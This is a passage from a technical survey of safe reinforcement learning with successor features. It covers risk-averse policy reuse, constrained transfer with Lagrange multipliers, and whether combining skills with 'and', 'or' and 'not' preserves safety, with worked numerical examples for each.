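Here $R$ is the total reward, which varies from run to run, and $\beta$ sets the agent's attitude to risk. A negative $\beta$ gives bad outcomes extra weight, and the utility approaches the ordinary average as $\beta$ approaches 0. With $\beta = -0.1$, the value they used on the trap grid, the risky route above is worth only 0.62 points, while the safe one is still worth 10.

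An agent can't easily recalculate this utility for every new set of weights, so they use an approximation based on the mean and the variance:

$$U_\beta[R] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[R]$$

For each stored policy the agent now keeps two forecasts. The successor features $\psi$ are the expected totals of the features, as before. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each total varies between runs and how far the totals rise and fall together. Under new weights $w$, the score of a stored policy is

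$$\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w + \frac{\beta}{2}\, w^\top \Sigma^\pi(s,a)\, w$$

so the agent can still evaluate old skills on a new task without retraining. It can learn $\Sigma$ in a similar way to $\psi$. If $\delta$ is the error in the forecast that one step reveals, then

$$\delta = \phi + \gamma\,\psi^\pi(s',\pi(s')) - \psi^\pi(s,a), \qquad \Sigma^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\delta^\top + \gamma^2\,\Sigma^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

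Changing the weights affects the variance term and a penalty differently. Reversing the sign of every weight turns a penalty into a reward but leaves $w^\top\Sigma w$ unchanged, so no chord can make the agent seek variance. Multiplying every weight by ten raises the expected return tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, which makes the agent more cautious, whereas a fixed penalty for a spill has less influence on the agent's choices as the reward for delivery grows.

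Variance is different from harm, however. The delivery robot with the chord "hasty minus careful" earns 5 points for every fall. If it is risk-averse, it prefers a route on which it is certain to fall once to one on which it falls only occasionally.

The approximation is also inaccurate for rare disasters, which are the main reason to want risk aversion. The risky route has a variance of about 110, so its approximate score is 11.5 − 5.5 = 6.0, but its exact utility is 0.62. An agent using the approximation would choose this route over a safe one worth 4 points.

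With a score for risk in place, the GPI guarantee holds again. If no estimated utility is off by more than $\epsilon$, the episode ends at step $T$ and the agent is now at step $h$, then the combined policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$Q^{\pi}_{h,\beta}(s,a) \ \ge\ \max_i Q^{\pi_i}_{h,\beta}(s,a) - 2(T-h+1)\,\epsilon$$

where $Q_{h,\beta}$ is the entropic utility of the reward still to come. The possible loss grows with the number of steps left: with 35 steps to go and an error of 0.1, it is 7 points. The error $\epsilon$ has to cover mistakes in $\psi$ and $\Sigma$ as well as the gap between the approximate and the exact utility, which was more than 5 points for the risky route.

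The theorem applies to any deterministic stored policies, whether or not they are risk-averse, because the risk aversion comes from how the agent compares them. But it only guarantees a result at least as good as the best stored policy. If every stored policy is risky, the agent may have no safe option.

### How combining skills changes risk

A combination can be much riskier than its parts even if every skill behaves exactly as it did before. Suppose a robot makes deliveries in the north and the south of a town, and one feature counts the points from each side. Each total has a variance of 1. The same storms delay both sides, so the covariance is 0.9. Adding and subtracting the two features gives

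$$\mathrm{Var}(X+Y) = 1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.9 = 3.8, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = 1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0.2$$

The variance of the sum is almost four times that of either feature, and the variance of the difference is only a fifth. Predicting this requires the covariance as well as the two variances. An agent that ignores the covariance calculates a variance of 2 in both cases.

That error can change what the agent does. Let $\beta = -1$, and suppose the round trip to both sides has an expected return of 1.5 and staying at the depot is worth 0. The correct score for the trip is 1.5 − 1.9 = −0.4, so the robot should stay. Without the covariance, the score is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the robot makes the trip.

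### Risk aversion in four rooms and on a robot arm

Gimelfarb and colleagues ran their first full test in the four rooms where Barreto and colleagues had tested successor features. They added traps and ran 128 tasks, again with new random rewards for the objects in each. Each step on a trap square had a 5% chance of ending the episode with a loss of 2 points. One feature recorded when this happened, and the agent learned $\psi$ and the full matrix $\Sigma$ in tables.

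With $\beta = -2$, failures per task gradually fell over the series, while they rose slightly for an agent that ignored risk. The risk-averse agent collected less reward because it avoided the objects in the two dangerous rooms. Lowering $\beta$ from 0 to −4 reduced its total reward by about a quarter. A risk-averse method that reused old policies without successor features lost about three quarters over the same range. On 27 further tasks, with no more training, the agent almost always kept away from the dangerous objects. However, the traps had a weight of −2 in every task, so the test changed only the agent's goals and never reversed the penalty.

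The second test used a simulated two-jointed arm that had to hold its tip near a target. The agent trained on four targets and then had to reach eight new ones. Six of the twelve targets lay inside small danger zones, where the arm had a 3.5% chance per step of losing 3 points.

An agent that ignores risk has good reason to enter these zones, because it loses about 0.1 points per step there on average, compared with 0.24 at the edge, where the arm is further from its target. Over a long run with $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected losses add up to about 1.05 points at the centre and 2.4 at the edge. With $\beta = -3$, the variance of the failures adds a penalty of 2.4 points at the centre, for a total of about 3.45, so the edge is better. The risk-averse arm learned to hover at the edge, even around targets it had never trained on, and had considerably fewer failures in the tests than the version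 that ignored risk.

At most settings of $\beta$, a risk-averse agent without successor features had slightly fewer failures still. But it also missed some of the targets, which probably kept it out of the danger zones around them. Its low failure count therefore reflects poor performance at least as much as caution.

In the arm test, the agent ignored the covariances between features. A neural network estimated a separate distribution for each of the 13 features, because a joint distribution would have been too large to learn. When Gimelfarb and colleagues tried to learn the covariances with a network and the recursion above, errors built up and the variances were wrong. The simplified agent therefore can't tell a combination with a variance of 3.8 from one with a variance of 0.2.

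The arm test hardly exposes this weakness because each task weights only two features, closeness to one target and failures. The two tend to rise together near a dangerous target, and failures have a negative weight, so leaving out the covariance probably made the arm a little too careful. An agent that adds up many skills with positive weights would not be careful enough whenever those skills tend to go wrong at the same time.

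Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) offer a way to fill this gap in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*. Their method learns the whole distribution of what a policy may encounter, instead of an average and a separate variance for each feature. They show that an agent can then evaluate the risk of a stored policy under a new reward without retraining.

Variance includes good surprises as well as bad ones, a more basic drawback that a better estimate would not remove. In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a risk-averse agent in the four rooms with objects that gave a reward only 5% of the time. The agent didn't collect them, although they could only help it. Their own method limits harm instead, so it doesn't treat an uncertain reward as a danger.

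### Why the old price fails in a new task

Ordinary GPI can violate a limit on harm, as Feng and colleagues point out, because the best permitted policy depends on the limit as well as the reward. Suppose a robot may cause at most 2 units of harm on average. A detour earns 6 points and causes 1 unit of harm. A shortcut earns 8 points in the old task and 10 in the new one, but causes 4 units of harm. GPI that considers only reward takes the shortcut in both tasks, even though it exceeds the limit.

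With the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ as the price of harm, each route has the score

$$\text{reward} - \lambda\,(\text{harm} - 2)$$

| Multiplier | Detour (both tasks) | Shortcut (old task) | Shortcut (new task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 4/3 | 7.33 | 5.33 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

In the old task, a multiplier of 1 is enough to make the robot take the detour. The new task changes only the reward, but with the same multiplier the shortcut now scores 8 points and the detour 7, so the robot takes the shortcut and causes twice the permitted harm. The detour scores higher only if $6 + \lambda > 10 - 2\lambda$, so the multiplier $\lambda$ must be greater than 4/3.

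Feng and colleagues build this price into successor features. They express both the reward and the constraint as weighted sums of the same features, with weights $w_r$ and $w_c$, so the agent can evaluate each stored policy on both. They write the limit as a minimum: $c$ is a score for safety, such as 1 point for each step inside the safe set, and the agent must expect to collect at least $m$ of these points. The Lagrangian of a policy is

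$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^{\pi}(s) + \lambda\left(V_c^{\pi}(s) - m\right)$$

where $V_r$ and $V_c$ are the expected totals of reward and safety from state $s$. Once the agent has an estimate $\tilde\lambda$ of the right multiplier, it can apply GPI to the two totals together:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a\ \max_i\ \left\{ Q_r^{\pi_i}(s,a) + \tilde\lambda\, Q_c^{\pi_i}(s,a) \right\}$$

Their Proposition 1 compares this policy with the best permitted policy $\pi_j^*$ for the new task $j$, given the best policies for old tasks $i$. Let $Q_{j,\lambda}$ be the expected reward plus $\lambda$ times the surplus of safety over $m$, and let $\lambda^*$ be the correct multiplier for each task. Then

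$$Q^{\pi_j^*}_{j,\lambda_j^*} - Q^{\pi}_{j,\tilde\lambda_j} \ \le\ \min_i \left\{ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big( \phi_{\max}\lVert w_{r,j} - w_{r,i}\rVert + \phi_{\max}\lVert \lambda_j^* w_{c,j} - \lambda_i^* w_{c,i}\rVert + |\lambda_j^* - \tilde\lambda_j| + \epsilon(1+\tilde\lambda_j)\Big) + 2m\,|\lambda_j^* - \lambda_i^*| \right\}$$

The bound is small if the agent already has a skill for a task with similar rewards and similarly weighted constraints, and if it has estimated the new multiplier well. The term with $\epsilon$, the largest error in the stored forecasts, grows with the multiplier, so weighting harm heavily also magnifies errors in forecasting it. Like the earlier bounds, this one is loose. If the robot keeps its old multiplier of 1 when it needs 4/3, and $\gamma = 0.95$, the bound allows a loss of 13 points from that error alone, which is more than the total reward from either route.

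The proposition also bounds only a combination of reward and weighted safety, not the harm itself. Extra reward can make up for a breach of the limit, so an agent can satisfy the bound and still cause too much harm.

### Finding the new price

The usual method, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the price. On a new task that would mean training from scratch, which transfer is supposed to avoid. Feng and colleagues therefore search only among the stored policies, using forecasts the agent already has. The agent starts with $\lambda = 0$, finds the stored policy with the highest Lagrangian, and updates the price:

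$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda - \eta\left(V_c^{\pi_i}(s) - m\right)\right)$$

The published formula has the reward value $V_r$ in place of $V_c$, but the slope of the Lagrangian with respect to $\lambda$ is the constraint value minus the threshold. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises if the chosen policy is not safe enough and falls if it is safer than required. The step size $\eta$ shrinks over time. For the robot with two routes, steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on produce $\lambda$ values of 0, 2, 1.5, 1.17, 1.67 and 1.47, and the sequence settles at 4/3.

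At a penalty of exactly 4/3, both routes score 7.33, so the penalty alone doesn't determine which one the robot takes. The method converges to a mixture in which the robot takes the detour two times in three and the shortcut otherwise. This causes exactly 2 units of harm on average and earns 7.33 points. The mixture meets the limit only on average, because one run in three causes 4 units. A robot that always takes the highest-scoring route doesn't mix, so a tiny error in its forecasts could send it down the shortcut every time. A designer who wants the detour must set the penalty slightly above the estimate.

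The search also works only if some mixture of the stored policies meets the limit. If the robot knew only the shortcut, the penalty on harm would rise forever and the robot would still cause 4 units of harm.

Because the right weight on harm depends on the state, Feng and colleagues let the agent re-estimate it at intervals while it acts. The threshold in their formula stays the same each time, so harm the agent has already done doesn't reduce how much more harm it may do in the rest of the run.

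### Estimated prices in practice

Feng and colleagues tested their method in the four rooms, on the robot arm, and in a more complex simulation where a robot's state consists of 77 numbers. In that simulation, the robot can touch two buttons on its way to a goal, one in a safe place and one inside a trap. As in the example of the two routes, the harm stayed the same across the four tasks while the rewards changed. The dangerous button was worth 1 point in one task and 5 in another.

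In all three settings, their method generally had the fewest failures of the transfer methods, including the risk-averse one by Gimelfarb and colleagues. However, the main four-room test put the risk-averse method at a disadvantage. Each step on a trap always lost 0.1 points, instead of carrying a small chance of a large loss, so the traps themselves created little variance for the method to detect. When they brought back the random traps and danger zones, the two methods were about equally safe.

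The experiments in the four rooms also compared estimated multipliers with fixed ones. With a multiplier fixed at 0, the agent ignores harm, and with one fixed at 1, it subtracts harm from reward. Estimated multipliers led to fewer failures than either. When the agent updated its estimate less often, failures increased, but it still did much better than with a fixed multiplier.

In another comparison, Feng and colleagues kept the estimated multiplier but no longer let the agent choose among several stored policies. The agent had about as many failures as before but collected less reward. This suggests that the library of skills mainly improved the agent's performance, and that most of its safety came from the newly estimated multiplier.

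The agent still had accidents during training because it took a random action 12% of the time to explore. Failures almost stopped when this exploration was turned off after 64 of the 128 tasks. So a method whose finished policy stays within a limit can still exceed that limit many times while it learns.

### When the danger moves

In these tests the dangerous places stayed where they were. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, ask how quickly an agent can adapt when the cost itself changes. Their method, SafeDSR, which they published in July 2026, learns one set of successor features and puts two sets of weights on it, one for reward and one for cost. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

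$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\,(K(s,a) - b)$$

where $K$ is the expected cost and $b$ the budget. After each episode it compares the actual cost $C_{\mathrm{ep}}$ with the budget and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(C_{\mathrm{ep}} - b)\right)$$

The penalty weight affects only the choice of action, so the agent doesn't have to relearn its forecasts when the weight changes. It would have to relearn if it had learned a single value for reward minus the weighted penalty.

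Girstl and colleagues tested SafeDSR in a simulated maze with one, two or three rooms. The limit was five steps on certain cells per episode. With one room, the best existing methods reached the goal within the limit in more than 80% of episodes by the end of training, and SafeDSR did so in about 70%. SafeDSR was the only method to exceed 60% with two rooms and 30% with three. Tuning may explain part of this lead, because the researchers tuned SafeDSR for the task but ran most of the other methods with default settings. At a rate just over 30%, the agent would still miss the goal or exceed the limit in many episodes.

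They then took an agent that had trained with costly cells in the shape of a diamond and gave it either a large costly square or an inverted diamond, with the safe and costly cells swapped. For the square, retraining the reward and cost weights was enough for the agent to quickly start walking around the costly area. The agent also found a way through the inverted diamond, although its old habits were the exact opposite of what it needed.

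The inverted diamond also showed a side effect of caution. An agent that has always avoided a region knows little about it, so its features may describe that region badly. Girstl and colleagues countered this by first training the features on random positions from the whole maze. Without this step, training the full network further sometimes made the agent's behaviour worse.

SafeDSR has no guarantee while the agent adapts. Girstl and colleagues rely on a general result that multiplier methods find the best permitted policy given unlimited data. Until the agent has learned the new cost weights, it acts on the old ones and may run into the new danger. Even afterwards, its forecasts describe the old policy until it has retrained them. SafeDSR also has only one set of successor features, so the tests show how one skill adapts to a new cost, but not what happens when the agent combines several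 skills.

### When the ground changes

All of these methods assume that an action has the same effects in every task. A robot that learned to walk on a dry floor and now has to cross a wet one violates that assumption. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, published in September 2026, let both the reward and the effects of actions vary. They write the probability of each next state as a weighted sum of known patterns, with weights $p$, just as the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $w$. The forecast for each stored policy becomes a matrix $M$, and its value under new conditions is

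$$Q(s,a) = p^\top M(s,a)\, w$$

This lets the agent estimate, without retraining, how well an old skill would perform under new conditions and with new goals. The estimate is exact only for the first step, because $M$ still reflects the old conditions for every later step.

Nikulski and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward the combined policy can lose compared with the best policy for the new task. Suppose each stored skill comes from a task with reward weights $z$ and conditions $q$. Let $\kappa_{pq}$ be a bound on the difference between the old and new transition probabilities, and $\rho$ the largest error in the learned matrices. The loss is at most

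$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left( \phi_{\max}\min_{(z,q)}\left(\lVert w - z\rVert + \frac{\kappa_{pq}}{1-\gamma}\lVert z\rVert\right) + \frac{\gamma\,\phi_{\max}\lVert w\rVert}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_{(z,q)}\kappa_{pq} + \lVert w\rVert\,\rho \right)$$

If all tasks share the same conditions, every $\kappa_{pq}$ is 0 and the bound reduces to the earlier one for changes in reward. Otherwise, the $\kappa$ term with the minimum stays small as long as the library has one skill from a similar task. The $\kappa$ term with the maximum depends on the skill from the least similar conditions, because GPI might select that skill at any step. Adding a skill learned on a dry floor can therefore weaken the guarantee for an agent that is about to cross ice.

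For long tasks the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\phi_{\max}\lVert w\rVert = 1$, a difference of 0.01 in the transition probabilities allows a loss of 152 points from the maximum alone, although no two policies in such a task can differ by more than 40 points.

The experiment used a very small grid, three squares by four, with one exit worth 1 point and another worth −1. The agent sometimes slips sideways, and the right amount of caution depends on how often. It should take the shortest path past the bad exit if its moves are reliable, and go the long way round if they aren't. Nikulski and colleagues trained the agent on four combinations of slipperiness and penalty per step, then evaluated it on 620 combinations, telling it the true weights for each.

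The new method chose the best action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for a method with the same training but no representation of how actions' effects change. Versions of the new method trained only on changes in slipperiness reached 91.3%, and versions trained only on changes in step cost reached 86.8%, so in this grid knowing how slippery the ground was mattered more than knowing the reward. These percentages count all mistakes equally, whether the agent makes them next to the bad exit or far away from it.

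Robust successor features help the agent adapt to conditions that it already knows or can estimate. Despite the name, they don't prepare it for the worst case, and the theorem contains no limit on harm. Yet a change in the floor can make a robot break such a limit. Suppose a wet floor raises the harm on the robot's detour from 1 unit to 3. Both routes now exceed the limit of 2, and no penalty on harm can fix that, but a robot with forecasts from a dry floor still counts 1 unit for the detour and takes it. If harm were one of the features, forecasts updated for the wet floor could in principle expose the problem before the robot set out, though Nikulski and colleagues didn't test this.

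## Is the result safe when skills are joined by "and", "or" and "not"?

People often give tasks with logical words in them, such as "fetch something that is blue and square" or "drive to the recycling plant, but not through the housing estate". An agent can follow these without new training by using simple formulas to combine the values that its stored skills assign to each action. The formulas are exact under strict assumptions, but they reliably preserve caution only if every skill has the same caution on the way to its goal. If each skill has learned to avoid a different danger, the combined skill can enter one of those dangers or move back and forth forever.

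Suppose two skills give two actions these scores:

| Action | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Average | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 12 | −4 | 4 | 12 | −4 |
| b | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 |

The negative score from Skill 2 amounts to a veto on action a. Taking the minimum preserves this veto and selects action b. Taking the average selects action a, because the 12 points from Skill 1 outweigh the negative score. Skill 2 would have to score action a below −5 to change that. Taking the maximum also selects action a, but this is correct for "or", where satisfying one skill is enough.

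Even the minimum preserves a veto only if both skills use the same scale. If Skill 2 scored every action 20 points higher, it would give a 16 and b 23. It would still score b 7 points above a, but the minimums would be 12 for a and 4 for b, so the agent would choose a.

### Maximum and average

*Will it Blend?* (Van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018) proves that taking the maximum of the skills' values gives the best possible value for "or" if nothing happens by chance and the tasks differ only in the rewards for their final states. The agent needs to reach only one of the goals, so it can pick the skill with the higher forecast and follow it to the end, and that forecast will be correct. Generalized policy improvement also takes a maximum over skills, but it guarantees only that the agent does at least as well as with its best stored skill.

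"And" is harder because the agent can't follow two skills at once. Van Niekerk and colleagues restate a result by Haarnoja and colleagues for agents that lose points when they stray from a reference policy. If a task's reward is the average of two skills' rewards, its true value $Q^*$ satisfies

$$Q_{\text{ave}} \ \ge\ Q^* \ \ge\ Q_{\text{ave}} - C$$

where $Q_{\text{ave}}$ is the average of the two skills' values. The correction $C$ depends on how much the two policies differ, and it builds up over the steps ahead. The average is therefore never too low, and it has the most room to be too high where the skills disagree, which is exactly where a veto matters.

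Averaging two tasks' rewards differs from joining the tasks with "and", because an agent can still earn reward by satisfying only one of them. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) gives the example of one task that rewards reaching the left of a plane and another that rewards reaching the bottom. The average also rewards the top left, so an agent may go there instead if the bottom left is far away.

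### The Boolean task algebra

Nangue Tasse and colleagues found exact formulas for combining skills with "and", "or" and "not". The formulas require that the tasks share the same states and actions, that each action always has the same effect in a given state, and that the tasks' rewards differ only in the final states. For all the laws of logic to hold, each final state must also have one of just two rewards, one for a right ending and one for a wrong ending.

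Ordinary values are not enough for combining skills, because they describe only the best goal for each skill. Suppose a robot loses 0.1 points per step and earns 2 points for picking up a correct object and 0 for a wrong one. A blue circle is 2 steps away, a beige square is 3 and a blue square is 10. The skill for blue objects has a value of 1.8, from the circle, and the skill for squares has a value of 1.7, from the beige square. Neither value reflects the blue square.

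The agent therefore stores an extended value $\bar{Q}(s,g,a)$ for every goal $g$, including goals that are wrong for the task. In training, it receives a very large penalty if it ends anywhere other than $g$, so it learns how to reach each goal and what reaching it is worth. The formulas are

$$\bar{Q}_{1 \text{ and } 2} = \min\{\bar{Q}_1, \bar{Q}_2\}, \qquad \bar{Q}_{1 \text{ or } 2} = \max\{\bar{Q}_1, \bar{Q}_2\}, \qquad \bar{Q}_{\text{not } 1} = (\bar{Q}_{\text{all}} + \bar{Q}_{\text{none}}) - \bar{Q}_1$$

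where $\bar{Q}_{\text{all}}$ belongs to a task in which every ending is right and $\bar{Q}_{\text{none}}$ to one in which every ending is wrong. The agent combines the values goal by goal and then heads for the goal with the highest result:

| Task | Blue circle | Beige square | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 1.8 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| square | −0.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| blue and square | −0.2 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
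| not blue | −0.2 | 1.7 | −1.0 |

The minimum is exact here because each value is the penalty for travelling to a goal plus the reward at the end, and the penalty for reaching a given goal is the same in every task. The skills' values for that goal can therefore differ only in the final reward.

So if every task penalizes spills on the way, combining tasks with "and", "or" and "not" leaves that penalty unchanged. The formula for "not" counts the penalty twice inside the brackets and subtracts it once outside, which leaves one penalty with its original sign. A negative weight on the option keyboard would reverse the sign. But the designer can't include a penalty in one task and leave it out of another.

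An agent that had learned two base skills, reaching the top rooms and reaching the left rooms of a four-room grid, could solve 16 tasks without more training. In a version with 40 goals, it needed only seven base skills. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also combined skills learned from images in a video game so that the agent could collect objects that were blue, square, both, or exactly one of the two. When they relaxed their assumptions about chance and rewards in further tests, the policies were still optimal or very close to it. These experiments measured returns, and the agent did not have to avoid anything on its way.

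### When the minimum is too optimistic

Suppose a robot in a corridor can leave by a door behind it for 4 points or go forward to a fork. Both branches lead to the same exit, worth 10 points. Zone A fills the right branch and zone B fills the left. One skill loses 20 points for entering zone A, so it turns left at the fork. The other loses 20 points for entering zone B, so it turns right.

Both skills give "forward" a score of 10, because each score is calculated as if its own skill will choose the turn at the fork. The minimum is also 10, so the robot goes forward instead of leaving by the door. At the fork, a left turn scores 10 under the first skill and −10 under the second, and a right turn has the reverse scores. Both turns therefore have a minimum of −10, and the robot can no longer reach the exit without entering a forbidden zone.

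Goal-indexed values solve this problem only if the two branches have separate exits. The second skill would then value the left exit at −10 and the first would value the right exit at −10, so the minimum would be −10 for both exits and the robot would use the door. With a shared exit, the skills value the goal equally and differ only in how they value the routes to it, a difference the algebra's assumptions rule out.

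Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, drop those assumptions. They allow chance and any rewards along the way, and define "and" by taking the lower of the two rewards at every step. The formulas then become bounds:

$$Q_{1 \text{ and } 2} \ \le\ \min\{Q_1, Q_2\}, \qquad Q_{1 \text{ or } 2} \ \ge\ \max\{Q_1, Q_2\}$$

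When skills are joined by "and", the true value can be much lower than the minimum of the two skills' values but never higher, because no policy can earn more from the lower rewards than it could from either skill's rewards alone. Using the minimum can therefore make an action look safer than it is. In the corridor, the minimum for "forward" is 10, but the true value is −10.

Adamczyk and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which subtracts the value of a further task from the minimum. In that task, the agent is rewarded for each fall in the minimum that the original rewards don't account for. In the corridor, ignoring discounting, the minimum falls from 10 to −10 at the fork before the robot has lost any points, so the further task has a value of 20 and the lower bound is −10. This would reveal the trap before the robot sets out, but the agent has to solve the further task first, so combining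 the skills now takes extra work.

### Avoiding places on the way

In the original algebra, "not" applies only to where the agent finishes. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) extends "not" to places the agent should avoid on the way. An expanded version, *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics* (2024), describes a truck that collects waste from residential and commercial zones. The truck must avoid residential zones when its load is hazardous, so the same zone is sometimes a goal and sometimes an obstacle. With the original "not residential", the truck wouldn't end its route in a residential zone, but it could still drive through one.

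Training each route separately would require 20 policies for ten collection areas and five processing plants: one for each area and two for each plant, one with the ban and one without. Leahy and colleagues need six policies, one for each of the five types of zone and one for avoiding residential zones.

Their ideal route enters no marked region except the goal. If no such route exists, they offer two rules:

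- Minimum violation: enter as few other regions as possible, whatever they are.
- Prioritised safety: never enter the expressly forbidden regions, and enter as few of the others as possible.

They enforce these rules with a ladder of penalties, each a multiple $\eta$ of the one below. With a step penalty $R$ of −0.1 and $\eta = 50$, the ladder looks like this:

| Event | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
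| an ordinary step | $R$ | −0.1 |
| passing through a region that isn't the goal | $\eta R$ | −5 |
| passing through an expressly forbidden region | $\eta^2 R$ | −250 |
| reaching the intended goal when it is wrong for the task | $\eta^2 R$ | −250 |
| ending in a region other than the intended goal | $\eta^3 R$ | −12,500 |

The multiplier $\eta$ is roughly the number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid a region. With $\eta = 50$, it accepts a detour of 40 steps but not 60, so the proofs hold only if $\eta$ is at least as large as the longest detour the agent may need. Leahy and colleagues say a smaller value is often enough in practice, and a very large one slows learning.

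Suppose the truck can reach a plant in 10 ordinary steps by crossing one residential zone, or in 30 by crossing two commercial zones. Under minimum violation, the truck loses 6 points on the short route and 13 on the long one, so it drives through the residential zone. Under prioritised safety, it would lose 251 points on the short route, 250 of them for crossing the residential zone, so it takes the long one.

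### Why two bans can conflict

Leahy and colleagues prove that the minimum, the maximum and the formula for "not" all preserve the minimum-violation rule. The proof works because the penalties for passing through regions depend on the intended goal, not the skill. If a goal is acceptable under two skills, the best way to reach it is the same for both, as in the original algebra. Combining skills can't create conflicts between different kinds of caution, because all the skills have the same kind.

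Prioritised safety breaks this agreement, because only the skill for "not residential" has the extra penalty for residential zones. The formula for "not" can't produce that penalty from a skill for reaching residential zones, since it only swaps right and wrong endings. Leahy and colleagues therefore train each negated skill separately, rewarding it for ending outside the forbidden regions and penalising it heavily for passing through them.

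One such skill can be combined safely with ordinary ones if a permitted route exists. Two such skills can fail as they did in the corridor, because each stores the best routes for its own ban and neither stores the best route for both. The usual result is an endless loop, which Leahy and colleagues call chattering. If the robot in the corridor can step back from the fork, both skills give that move a score of about 10, because each score assumes the robot will go forward again and take that skill's own turn. The robot steps back, goes forward to the fork, where neither turn is acceptable, and steps back again.

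To rule this out, Leahy and colleagues propose using only one negated skill at a time. That skill can cover several bans, such as "neither residential nor commercial", but the agent must learn them together in advance. Alternatively, the agent can store extra routes for different sets of regions that it may enter. If a route might need any combination of $n$ regions, the agent must store $2^n$ times as many values, or 64 times as many for six regions. So the agent can't simply learn two bans separately and rely on the minimum to enforce both.

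A robot whose actions are forces can't score every possible action, so for "and", Leahy and colleagues let each skill propose its best action and choose the proposal with the lower score. This works for minimum violation, but with two different bans, the right action may be a compromise that neither skill proposes.

### How well it works

Leahy and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where they could calculate exact values, in a game where the agent collects coloured shapes, and in a physics simulation. In the game, they allowed 2 million training steps without penalties and 2 million with them, though about half as many were enough in each stage. They then added 20,000 to 60,000 steps with objects close together, because the agent had mostly seen spread-out objects. In the simulation, the robot had 96 distance readings and trained for up to 4 million steps on random layouts, plus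 1 million on the layout used in the demonstration.

The combined skills worked as instructed. The simulated robot, for example, went to the nearest sphere that wasn't purple, and to a blue sphere while avoiding the other objects. In the grid, combinations of several negated skills often worked without the extra precautions. But the main results are sample routes from policies that Leahy and colleagues chose as the best from four random seeds, so they don't show how often the method fails. The penalties also made training harder, because an agent collects many of them while exploring.

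In *Comp-LTL*, Bergeron, Serlin and Leahy (2024) gave agents four instructions in the same kind of game and counted the objects they collected that the instructions didn't call for. The agent with minimum-violation skills collected none, the agent with skills from the original algebra collected one, and agents trained from scratch for each instruction collected three in total. Given "eventually blue, and never square", the agent with the original skills collected no wrong objects, but it failed the task because it never reached anything blue. Four instructions are too few to estimate a failure rate. The minimum-violation skills took 32% longer to train on average, but an agent could then plan for a new instruction in less than a tenth of a second.

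The proofs assume that the effect of every action is certain. A route along the edge of a forbidden zone is then as safe as one far from it, so the agent has no reason to keep its distance. If the truck can skid, the route along the edge is dangerous. Training with skids would teach each skill to leave a margin, but the minimum would then be only an upper bound. Leahy and colleagues say that determinism is easy to relax in practice, but they don't measure how many violations that causes.

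### When the goal should come first

Leahy and colleagues say their 2023 method puts reaching the goal first and breaks safety conditions as little as possible. The penalties in their proof reflect this, with a penalty of $\eta^4 R$ for never finishing, which is 625,000 points in the example above. If the only way to the plant leads through a residential zone, a truck following the minimum-violation rule drives through it.

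This order is reasonable if stopping is worse than the violation, for example when a rescue robot has to cross a freshly painted floor to reach an injured person. It is also reasonable if the marked regions are only inconvenient, or if the harm is small and reversible. It is wrong for a hazardous-waste truck that can wait at the depot. The rule also counts all regions equally, so it picks a route through one school playground over a route through two car parks.

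Prioritised safety is better when the potential harm is serious, and the agent may give up the goal to respect a ban. But the proof of safe composition covers only cases where a permitted route exists. Without one, the agent may start to loop, even with a single negated skill. For example, a truck banned from a residential zone may shuttle back and forth outside it. This respects the ban, but the designer would have to separately provide the option of waiting somewhere safe.

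### A direct skill and a safe one

*Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition* (Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2026) describes an agent that learns two policies for each goal, a direct one for speed that ignores all other regions and a safe one that avoids them. The agent follows the direct policy until the next action would break a rule, then switches to the safe policy until the danger has passed.

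For "and", Chen and colleagues add the skills' values. A sum ranks actions in the same order as an average, so in the example at the start it would also choose action a, with 8 points against 7. Adding the values therefore doesn't preserve a skill's veto, and the system's caution depends on the switch, which works like a safety filter. The result is safe if the safe policy has no dead ends or loops.

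In a test with nine rooms, the agent had to reach the top right room without entering the top left one. The shortest permitted route took 25 steps. The safe policy took 30 because it also avoided a room that this task allowed, and the combination took 28. The combination didn't reach 25 because the agent switches policies only one step before a violation and doesn't plan for the danger earlier. One step is enough to turn away on a grid, but a fast-walking robot would be unable to stop in time.

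Chen and colleagues assume a fixed layout and actions with certain effects, and they train in a simulator, where accidents do no harm. They also warn that during training the safe policy treats connected regions as one area, so it never learns to avoid one part on the way to another. If a recycling plant borders a residential zone, the truck has not learned to keep out of the zone on its way to the plant. They advise designers to leave unmarked space between the places an agent should reach and the places it should avoid.

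## Does a sequence of safe skills stay safe?

Chen and colleagues' agent switches from a direct policy to a safe one, which must then handle whatever state the direct policy left the agent in. The same is true of every handover in a sequence of skills. Each skill is safe when it starts in the states it learned to start from, but the previous skill may end in a different state. Even if every handover works, the skills' small risks add up, and so does the harm each may cause.

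### Arriving too fast

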